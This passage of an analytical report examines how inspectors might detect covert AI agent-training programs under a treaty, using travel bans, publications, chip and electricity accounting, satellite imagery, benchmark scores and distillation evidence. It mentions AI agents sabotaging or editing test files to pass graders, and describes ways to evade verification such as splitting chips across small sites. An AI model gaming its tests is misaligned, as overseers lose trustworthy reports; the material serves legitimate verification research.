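New national rules in China that took effect on September 15, 2026 include exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security (AFP, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need approval to leave the country, even for short holidays. 吳 (2026) relays the report in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* and adds that officials expect the list of people to grow.

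None of this is good evidence of a covert agent program. China has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, some university researchers and state company executives for years, and the stated purpose of the new travel limits is to prevent technology leaks. DeepSeek and Alibaba also release their models openly, so the government has a reason to protect their staff from foreign recruiters whether or not a covert program exists.

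The list would be more informative than the policy. If officials choose people by importance, a foreign agency that learned the names could see which specialties the state was adding. The sudden addition of several experts in reinforcement learning environments would be interesting, particularly if they worked at institutions with no declared agent research.

The policy also weakens the other signals. Before the limits, an analyst might have had reason to look more closely at a Chinese researcher who stopped attending foreign conferences. Now the most likely explanation is that the researcher lacks a permit. When a government restricts travel for a whole profession, analysts can learn almost nothing from one person's absence.

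### Missing papers

The classic example of inferring secret work from a lack of publications is that of Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. In 1942, while a Red Army lieutenant, he searched foreign physics journals for recent work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a bomb, and urged him to start a Soviet program.

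The missing papers were strong evidence because an innocent explanation was so unlikely. Fission was among the most exciting subjects in physics, scientists normally hurried to publish, and the papers had stopped in several countries at once. Flerov also knew the field well enough to notice. He was right about the Americans and the British. Germany also had a uranium project but never came close to a bomb, so the missing papers were a poor guide to how far each country had got. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that the Soviet authorities recalled him from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed his suspicions about the Western work.

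Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, systematically collects and analyzes scientific papers, and he thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. Monitoring publications may work best against small, ideologically motivated groups, which might publish their results in defiance of a ban. These groups hire nobody, so the other signals in this section are weakest against them.

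Inferring secret work from a lack of publications, as Flerov did, works much less well for AI companies, because many have already stopped publishing for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. If nine in ten lawful developers keep quiet about how they train their models, silence is at most about 1.1 times as likely from a covert developer as from a lawful one. Silence is more informative when a company used to publish. DeepSeek has described its training in detailed papers, so if it suddenly stopped, that would deserve more attention than OpenAI's continued silence. It could still mean only that DeepSeek had become more worried about its competitors.

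Omitting one subject can reveal more than publishing nothing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the Smyth Report, the official American account of the atomic bomb project, which the government published five days after bombing Hiroshima. The paper quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who writes that the report hinted "by omission" at methods that probably would not work. Similarly, a laboratory that kept publishing about image recognition and chip efficiency but stopped publishing about long tasks would draw attention to the work it was hiding.

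How to interpret missing papers also depends on the type of rule. Scher suggests that a treaty restricting research could require inspectors to review papers before publication. An absence of papers on the restricted subjects would then normally reflect compliance. Under a rule that only banned agents, papers about tools would keep appearing, and an analyst could at least see which topics had disappeared.

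### Fewer people to observe

All of these signals depend on people, and AI developers are trying to do research with fewer of them. Research accounts for only 12 percent of the open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, where sales and related jobs are the largest category. These shares are low partly because both companies are expanding their sales quickly, so they do not measure automation.

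If a covert program needed only 20 people for work that once took 200, it would place about a tenth as many adverts and cause about a tenth as many unexplained departures. If it chose those 20 from staff it already trusted, there might be no adverts or departures at all. Counting critical researchers would also stop being useful, because that method works only if human skill is the limiting factor.

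According to Scher, AI systems are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An inspector could read everything a model wrote while doing research, whereas reading a person's private messages would be hard to justify. Such monitoring works only on computers the inspector already knows about.

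## Can chips, electricity and cloud contracts be matched against declared work?

Finding computers that nobody has declared is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Few companies make AI chips, and each chip can do only so much work in a day. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two. Inspectors would have to check that declared work accounts for everything the known data centers do. They would also have to check that nobody is hiding a data center or a large scattered collection of chips. An accountant could do both in five steps:

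1. Add up the chips that factories have made and trace them to their buyers.
2. Count the chips in known buildings.
3. Work out how much computing those chips could have done over some period.
4. Add up the computing that the owner has declared.
5. Subtract, and put a margin of error on the remainder.

If buyers own more chips than inspectors can find, somebody may be hiding chips. If the chips could have done more work than their owner declared, somebody may be using them for undeclared work.

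Counting production is the easiest part, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). Even so, chips can reach buyers who should not have them. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* reports that Chinese firms obtained millions of advanced dies (the silicon pieces inside finished chips) directly from the manufacturer, sometimes in violation of American rules.

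Koopmanschap and Barten start from a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Finding the buildings is much harder. Epoch AI's public catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the chips, or about three million. It is limited to the biggest sites and to public sources, so a government that could demand records would do better.

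### The accounts of an invented firm

Suppose a firm called Larkfield is allowed to build AI tools but not agents, and an inspector checks its accounts for one quarter. Sellers' records show that Larkfield has bought 21,000 H100s. The inspector counts 20,000 in its three data centers, and Larkfield has documents for 600 that it resold or returned as faulty. That leaves 400 unaccounted for, about 2 percent of the chips it bought.

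At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 20,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. In practice, chips perform far fewer because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If Larkfield's chips average 35 percent of their top speed, they can perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the quarter.

| Item | FLOP in the quarter | H100s busy all quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 35 percent of top speed | 5.4 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 |
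| Declared: training a new model | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 7,350 |
| Declared: answering customers | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 7,350 |
| Declared: experiments and tests | 0.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,950 |
| Unexplained | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,350 |

The inspector wants to ask Larkfield about those 2,350 chips, but that number depends on the 35 percent, which is a guess. At 30 percent, Larkfield has declared slightly more computing than its chips could have done, so no work is unexplained. At 40 percent, the unexplained work would have kept about 4,600 chips busy.

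A covert agent program could fit inside that margin. At Mechanize's rate, the computing for RL on 10,000 tasks would cost about $24 million, enough for 12 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100. If Larkfield did the work in one quarter, it would occupy about 5,600 chips and the inspector would probably notice. Spread over a year, it would occupy about 1,400 chips and fall within the uncertainty about efficiency.

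Checking more quarters would not help much, because the inspector's error about Larkfield's efficiency would probably be similar each time. Better measurement would reduce that error. Baker and colleagues propose putting sensors such as power meters in data centers to estimate how much computing the chips have done. Separate, physically secured chips would rerun parts of the declared work to check whether it needs as much computing as the owner claimed. This could expose the simplest way to cheat, which is to exaggerate the declared work, for instance by recording 3,000 chips for an experiment that needed 1,000. Baker and colleagues also discuss owners who repeat the same operations, which makes the totals harder to interpret. They describe the sensor method as promising but say it still has unsolved technical problems.

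### What electricity adds

Nvidia rates its standard eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip. Cooling and electrical losses raise this to about 1.4. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 1 kilowatt per chip, so estimates of a site's chip count from its electricity use can differ by 40 percent even without deception.

Newer chips do more work with the same power. Nvidia's eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, or roughly 2 kilowatts per chip with cooling. The conversions in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, imply that a B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. The table's two power figures for a chip released in 2026 are extrapolations. The lower one assumes that performance per watt has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2022, a rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*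 (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) takes from Epoch AI. The higher one assumes the slower rate of improvement between the H100 and the B200.

| Chip | Power per H100-equivalent | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 kW | 14 MW | 700 MW |
| B200 (2024) | 0.8 kW | 8 MW | 400 MW |
| 2026 chip, extrapolated | 0.2 to 0.45 kW | 2 to 4.5 MW | 100 to 225 MW |

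Larkfield's 20,000 H100s should draw about 28 megawatts at full load. If the electricity company's records showed 36, the extra eight could power about 5,700 undeclared H100s. But if Larkfield secretly replaced its H100s with B200s, the same 28 megawatts would run the equivalent of 35,000 H100s. An inspector therefore has to know the model of each chip as well as how much electricity the site uses.

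Electricity records could also help an agency find sites it doesn't know about, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most commercial buildings do not. However, cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and large refrigeration plants also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. They also cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for an agency to check one by one. At 100 kilowatts, enough for about 70 H100s, the candidates include millions of ordinary commercial customers. A site that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

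### What satellites can find

Analysts identify data centers in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but would need an array of cooling towers or very large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a building that small with so much cooling equipment would look unusual from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and 100 fit in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

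Joshua Clymer tested how well a computer program could pick out data centers in satellite images. It recognized every facility above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10 megawatts as roughly the smallest size that can be reliably detected, but they acknowledge that this rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

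They equate that limit with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but more computing power fits under it as chips improve. By the table's figures, a 10-megawatt building could hold about 7,000 H100s, or enough B200s to match 12,500 H100s. With chips released in 2026, it could hold between 22,000 and 50,000 H100-equivalents. So a treaty that relied on satellites would need to lower its power threshold every year or accept hidden sites with more computing power.

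The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize a data center in satellite images. The main hall is usually the largest building and often has a flat, pale roof. Rows of backup generators stand alongside it, and a substation is normally nearby. A large building with only trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. These features vary with climate. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

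The study applied these methods to two known sites. It followed construction over time at Khazna's data center in Ajman, in the Emirates, and identified equipment at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Both cases revealed discrepancies between what the companies had announced and what was visible. Imagery can therefore catch an owner who misreports progress at a known site. The study did not test whether imagery can find unknown sites, and it concentrated on facilities of at least 50 to 100 megawatts.

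Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in 2024 that images reveal little about how many chips a building holds, what type they are or how much power they use. According to the Federation's study, images do not show the chips but still allow broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI learns more by combining images with building permits and company documents, but a secret site would lack or falsify these records.

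Cost is a smaller obstacle. The study puts commercial images at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so one pass over the Emirates, about 84,000 square kilometers, would cost about $1.3 million at the lowest price. The bigger problem is that a secret program may not need a new building. Scher and Thiergart note that many existing data centers have enough spare power to host part of a scattered cluster, and recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of looking for buildings.

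### Rented computing

Larkfield could also rent chips from a cloud provider, perhaps in another country. The provider would have declared those chips and the building they were in would be known, so none would be missing from the world's inventory. The inspector would have to compare the provider's list of which customers used which chips, and for how long, with each customer's description of its own work. If the provider had sold Larkfield 12 million chip-hours and Larkfield had declared none of them, the gap would be obvious.

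A cloud provider knows who paid, how many chips they used and for how long, and may be able to see how much data the chips exchange. It may not know what the customer was computing. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could also detect chip rentals, since somebody has to pay for them.

A careful customer would split the job, much as some bank customers divide a large cash deposit to stay below a reporting threshold. Researchers call this compute structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist start from realistic assumptions about what cloud providers can observe and conclude that providers could probably detect it. That is encouraging for detecting a customer who opens several accounts with one company. But if Larkfield set up ten subsidiaries that each rented 140 chips from a different provider, each provider would see a small,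 unremarkable customer, just as sellers of training tasks would if a buyer split its order among them.

### Smuggled chips

The best real-world test of chip accounting is the American effort to keep advanced chips out of China, which began in October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total and 3 percent of the world's. These figures exclude chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

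Smuggling allegations in court documents and the press add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for almost nine-tenths of them. One concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Accounting is supposed to find unexplained gaps like this one of 50,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, but it came to light after more than two years of imports. The gap does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

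The other case involves employees of Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors allege that they sent $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents, to a front company that was passing them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. An inspector could have noticed this by comparing its orders with its buildings, without looking inside any of the servers.

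The indictment, public by late April 2026, specifies $510 million of servers that reached China in April and May 2025, so the public learned of those shipments up to a year later. The government knew earlier, because the Commerce Department had already put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the hold and the indictment.

Inspections don't always rule out smuggling either. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI nevertheless includes the broker's 2,400 chips in its list of smuggling cases. Public contracts are another source of evidence. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the research organization C4ADS, uses them to document AI chip purchases by Chinese universities. One contract lists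 its purpose as a facial-recognition server for smart classrooms. According to the fact sheet, checks on resellers and distributors still have gaps, even though American exporters must trace their products to the final user.

Nobody knows how many other cases there were. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25 percent of diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate of 660,000 depends heavily on that assumption. Epoch AI also used a second method, multiplying the number of chip dealers in China by their likely sales. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. That the medians are fairly close is some reassurance, but both ranges are very wide, and the two methods draw on some of the same cases.

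The smugglers had advantages that a treaty violator might not. Selling these chips is legal inside China, where reporters found more than 70 distributors, and no international inspectors were looking there. But reporters found the dealers because they have to advertise for customers, which a state buying for its own secret program would not need to do.

### How much could stay hidden

Researchers disagree about how much computing someone could hide under a treaty. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends that the United States and China monitor each other's chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. Its supplement on covert projects estimates that a skilled Chinese effort that started diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median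 estimate, which does not account for later detection, is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, though a branch of the scenario itself uses about 500,000.

A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty to halt advanced AI, has guessed a much lower range of 10,000 to 500,000. Most of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about the size of the world's stock. The AI Futures Project's scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, because the plan lets computing keep growing while it slows research. The 1.5 million figure is about 0.75 percent of that stock. If the MIRI researcher was assuming a stock closer to today's 20 million or so, the guess would be between 0.05 and 2.5 percent, which covers the other estimate's whole range.

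Other differences come from definitions. A year's head start gives the violator time to collect chips before anyone is counting. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a high standard, so the estimate could include a program that American analysts strongly suspected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives a slightly higher figure. It reports that the plan would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, through customer records and by finding the giant data centers, and that the other 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

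Past smuggling suggests that all these figures depend on good enforcement. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at 3 percent, twice the share that Plan A expects to remain hidden. However, the smugglers faced ordinary export controls, while Plan A assumes competent monitoring at both ends.

The total is also a poor guide to how easy each site would be to find. Scher and colleagues think that a data center with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably track sites of around 10,000. They expect inspectors to locate the large ones within days or weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about finding sites that a state is actively hiding, and do not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents could divide them among 50 sites of 10,000, each drawing between 2 and 14 megawatts depending on the chips,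 but it would then have to keep 50 sites secret instead of one.

### Programs too small to count

About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, far too few to show up in this accounting. Scher puts the total computation for such an innovation at around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in about a day and a half at top speed, or four days at 35 percent of it. They would draw about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

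Gundlach and colleagues, whom Scher cites, found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations changes with the scale of training, so researchers would still need to retest them on more chips. A group that starts from a downloaded model does not have to invent them, but the RL may take far more than eight chips. The 10,000-task example uses 1,400 chips for a year, which is too many for a garage but few enough to hide in a large company's accounts.

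Such a group could also spread its chips across many places. In distributed training, each site adjusts a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites combine their results over the internet. MIRI's draft treaty applies its limit of 16 H100-equivalents to chips that work together over a network. But MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that an evader could keep thousands of chips at sites that are each below the limit and, if inspectors found one site, deny that it was connected to anything.

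MIRI's remedy is to require registration based on memory as well as speed, so a site would also have to register if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This would prevent evaders from filling small sites with slow chips that have a lot of memory. In MIRI's simulations, the added rule nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and means evaders need five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each one, and an inspection of any site might uncover links to others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that such an operation could stay secret.

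That argument is persuasive for frontier models and weaker for agents. A program with 1,400 H100s would need only about 90 sites, each with 16 chips and using 22 kilowatts, so it would have hundreds of times fewer technicians and other witnesses who might talk than the case MIRI examined. RL also suits this arrangement, because a model can attempt thousands of tasks separately and send back only the results. However, the model would have to fit in one site's memory, which excludes the largest ones, and 90 secret sites are still a lot for a small group to run.

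### Quantity and purpose

Even accounts that balance would not show what the chips were doing. Larkfield's quarterly accounts include 2,950 chips' worth of "experiments and tests". If 1,400 of those chips were training an agent on simulated office work, every chip would still be accounted for, the electricity bill would match and the totals would add up.

Baker and colleagues would address this problem by checking that declared models came from the training their owners described, and by testing the models, data and code directly. An inspector who reran a sample of Larkfield's experiments might find that one consisted of filing expense claims in a copy of an office system.

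## Can a released product show that its maker trained agents in secret?

An inspector who has no right to rerun Larkfield's experiments can still test the model that Larkfield sells. The inspector predicts how well a model with only the declared training should handle long, multi-step tasks, measures how well Larkfield's model does, and looks for an explanation if it does better than predicted. Scher lists a version of this method among ways to check restrictions on AI research. Under the halt he has in mind, models aren't supposed to improve at all, so any improvement needs explaining. If the rule permits tools, models can keep improving legally, so the inspector has to know how well a model built only as a tool would handle long tasks.

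Suppose Larkfield has declared a model that answers questions and writes short pieces of code. The scores in this example are invented. The inspector has one test of 200 short tasks, which the model finishes in a single reply each, and another of 200 long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in an unfamiliar program. The inspector first runs both tests on ten models whose makers opened all their training records and never had the models practice multi-step work. Among these, a model that scores 70 percent on the short tasks scores about 18 percent on the long ones, give or take 6 points. Larkfield's model also scores 70 percent on the short tasks, but it scores 41 percent on the long ones. Chance typically moves a score on a 200-task test by three or four points, so it can't explain the 23-point excess.

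The strength of this evidence depends on how often lawful models show such an excess. Suppose 1 percent of developers like Larkfield run covert agent programs and half of those would release a model this good. If 2 percent of lawful developers would also release one, the likelihood ratio is 25 and the probability of a covert program rises from 1 percent to about 20 percent. But the inspector can't estimate that 2 percent from the ten reference models, because they were chosen for their clean records. Some lawful developers will have built on another company's model or copied its answers. If including them raises the share of lawful developers with such a model to 10 percent, the ratio falls to five and the probability to about 5 percent.

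### How much agent training changes the scores

Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, a public test made of real problems reported on GitHub. The model gets the program's code and a description of the problem, and succeeds if its change passes the program's own tests. SWE-bench Verified is a subset that people have checked.

*SWE-Universe* (2026) has the cleanest before-and-after comparison. It describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, as an agent on a large collection of coding environments. The training left out tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model and allowed up to 200 turns per attempt. The model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench rose from about 32 percent to a peak of 42 percent.

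Other comparisons show much bigger differences but don't separate their several causes. The SWE-bench Verified scores below come from *SWE-TRACE* (2026) and *SWE-Master* (2026), which report results for their own models and earlier ones.

| Starting model | Agent training | Scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None added | mini-SWE-agent | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | SWE-agent | 40.2% |
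| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | R2E-Gym | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | RL | R2E-Gym | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | mini-SWE-agent | 38.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | mini-SWE-agent | 63.5% |

The top three rows use the same starting model with three different scaffolds, so training can't account for the whole rise from 9 to 61. Comparing models in the same scaffold is fairer. In mini-SWE-agent, a model with 4 billion weights scored 38.9 percent after agent training, while OpenAI's far larger gpt-oss-120b scored 26.0 percent. The small model comes from a newer generation than Qwen2.5-Coder, but general ability is still a poor explanation when a small model beats much bigger ones only on long tasks. Hidden agent training should therefore be easiest to spot in small models.

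The prediction also assumes that lawful practice on bounded tasks doesn't improve performance on long ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a family of Nvidia models, reports a test of this. The developers gave a model RL on a bounded form of code repair, in which the prompt already contains the relevant part of the program and the model only has to write the fix. Its score in a bounded scaffold rose from 41.9 to 44.3 percent. In OpenHands, a scaffold where the model has to find its own way around the program, its score rose from 49.8 to 50.8 percent. The small gain in OpenHands gives the inspector only limited reassurance, because the practice barely improved the bounded skill either and the model was already good at agent work.

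All these figures are about programming. Agent training may change scores on office work by more or less.

### Habits that practice leaves behind

Training may also show in how a model carries out tasks. To use a tool, a model writes a request in a strict format that names the program and its inputs. A model trained to use tools does this correctly many times in a row and, when a request fails, tries something else. Correct formatting alone is weak evidence, because a lawful search assistant makes the same kind of request and the formats are publicly documented. Behavior late in a long task, such as at the fortieth step, is stronger evidence, since a tool that looks up one fact never gets that far.

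Familiarity with a particular environment would be stronger evidence. A seller's copy of an expense system contains details that exist nowhere else, such as invented employees or a misspelled menu. If Larkfield's model mentioned one of those employees before anyone had shown it the name, there would be few innocent explanations, mainly that the copy had leaked onto the web. But the model might not remember such details even after thousands of practice attempts. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) cites research that RL mostly sharpens behavior a model already has and adds very little new information.

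Attempts to cheat the grader are another possible sign of secret agent training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks in a sealed computing environment. The trainers conclude that the agent's commands need a filter, partly to stop it from "winning" by sabotaging the tests. A released model that looks for test files and edits them, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did, has probably been trained on automatically scored tasks. A lawful coding assistant could learn the same habit from short exercises, so the habit would be more suspicious in a model sold for answering customers' questions.

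### Was the model trained on these tasks?

Researchers have measured one kind of mark more carefully, using membership inference, which tests whether a given text or task was in a model's training data. An inspector could take the tasks a seller delivered to Larkfield and compare the model's behavior on them with its behavior on similar tasks it can't have seen. The seller's records can't show whether Larkfield trained on the tasks, but this comparison could.

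The traditional test measures how much probability the model assigns to a known answer. It suits supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce a fixed text, but RL gives the model no such text to memorize. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares the two on the same mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion weights. After supervised fine-tuning, the model assigned about 17 percent more probability (0.16 nats) to the answers of problems it had trained on than to those of problems it hadn't. After RL, the difference was less than about 1 percent (0.01 nats). An inspector who relied on this test would probably miss RL.

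*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives more reason for optimism, because its method examines how training changes the model's own answers and needs no fixed text. The paper finds that RL training remains detectable, more easily when it left a task-specific trace and less easily when the model could already do the task. This helps the inspector, since a model should be bad at long office tasks before it is trained on them. The auditor first learns to recognize traces using a stand-in model trained on known data. What the auditor learns often carries over to models of other sizes trained with the same RL algorithm, but less dependably to models trained with a different one. A covert developer would not disclose its algorithm, and could also blur the traces by altering the model's answers before users see them.

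*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* proposes a third method, which is to train the suspect model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the suspected text, and measure how close it gets. This only works if the inspector can adjust the model's weights, so the maker must either cooperate or have published them.

None of this yet gives an inspector an error rate for agent tasks, because the experiments mostly use mathematics problems with one right answer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a good design for measuring error rates. Its benchmark mixes half the problems from each of two American mathematics competitions into a much larger training set, and detectors must identify which half the model trained on. Someone could build the same kind of test from 200 expense-claim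 tasks.

### Lawful ways to get an unexpected skill

The simplest innocent explanation is that Larkfield's model is better at everything. The inspector has partly accounted for this by predicting the long-task score from the short-task score. General ability should raise scores on all kinds of long task, while practice in copies of office software should help most with office work.

Larkfield may also have trained its model on agent behavior by accident. Public websites and code repositories contain recordings of agents at work, and a company that collects web pages in bulk may include some of them in its training data. If that happened here, other models pretrained on similar data at about the same time should show a similar excess, and the skill should be strongest in programming, where public recordings are easiest to find. Larkfield could support this explanation by letting the inspector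 search its pretraining data.

Or Larkfield may have started from someone else's model. In 2026 Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2. A user on X claimed that it was just Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with added reinforcement learning. According to TechCrunch's *Cursor admits its new coding model was built on top of Moonshot*, a Cursor vice-president then confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model, but said that only about a quarter of the computing came from Kimi. Moonshot confirmed that the partnership was authorized. The case is an encouraging precedent because an outsider correctly identified a released product's undisclosed origin.

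Knowing the starting model changes the prediction. If Larkfield had started from an open model that already scored 38 percent on the long tasks, its excess would be 3 points instead of 23, leaving almost nothing to explain.

### Copying another company's agent

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) is the hardest explanation to distinguish from a covert program. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some use other companies' models with permission or under an open license. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American startup, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

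Distillation would clear Larkfield of running a large RL program, but Larkfield might still have broken the rule. Copying another model's answers to mathematics problems would only have trained a tool, but copying recordings of that model working through fifty-step tasks would have trained an agent. Larkfield could have done this by supervised fine-tuning, without buying environments and with far less computing than RL would need.

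American laboratories accuse Chinese competitors of copying this kind of skill. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges targeted tool use and the development of agents that operate computers, and MiniMax's 13 million targeted coding agents. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) listed seven Chinese laboratories and put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million.

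Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek prompted Claude to act as a grader for RL and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its RL environments, both of which go beyond copying answers. If so, evidence of distillation doesn't rule out a separate RL program and may even point to one.

Anthropic used internet addresses, account data and the infrastructure behind the requests to identify who ran the February campaigns to copy its models. It says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so the evidence can't have come from the product. The company whose model is copied is therefore the best source of evidence, because it can see things that no test of the finished product would show.

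The product itself can prove much less, as the dispute over Kimi K3 illustrates. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, promising performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (Reuters, 2026). Researchers interviewed by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, objected that there was no evidence for this, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead. Outsiders could use K3 as much as they liked, but this did not settle where its abilities came from.

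The American security agencies went further in September. In a joint advisory quoted by CyberScoop, they said that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. According to Caixin Global (2026), they argued that DeepSeek had used distillation since late 2024 to make training data for its R1 model, so its claim to have used trivial computing power was false. This is the inspector's reasoning applied to a real model: R1 was too good for its declared inputs, so there must have been another.

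The Chinese government rejects the accusations. National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’* quotes the foreign ministry calling them unfounded, and reports that the four companies named in the advisory did not immediately respond. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry's earlier statement on K3 claimed both that Chinese companies had not distilled American models and that everybody distills.

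On September 30 OpenAI accused Moonshot as well. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and traced a core group to people connected with Moonshot, which has previously denied building its models by distillation. In late October, Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) relayed a report that new models from both companies had benefited from distilling OpenAI's flagship model. That report rests largely on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK notes that similar outputs alone don't prove that one company trained on another's.

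The accusers sell competing products, and nobody has published the server logs or account records that would let outsiders check their claims. A court might have forced the release of some of these records, but a Chinese specialist told Caixin Global that American companies prefer lobbying to suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

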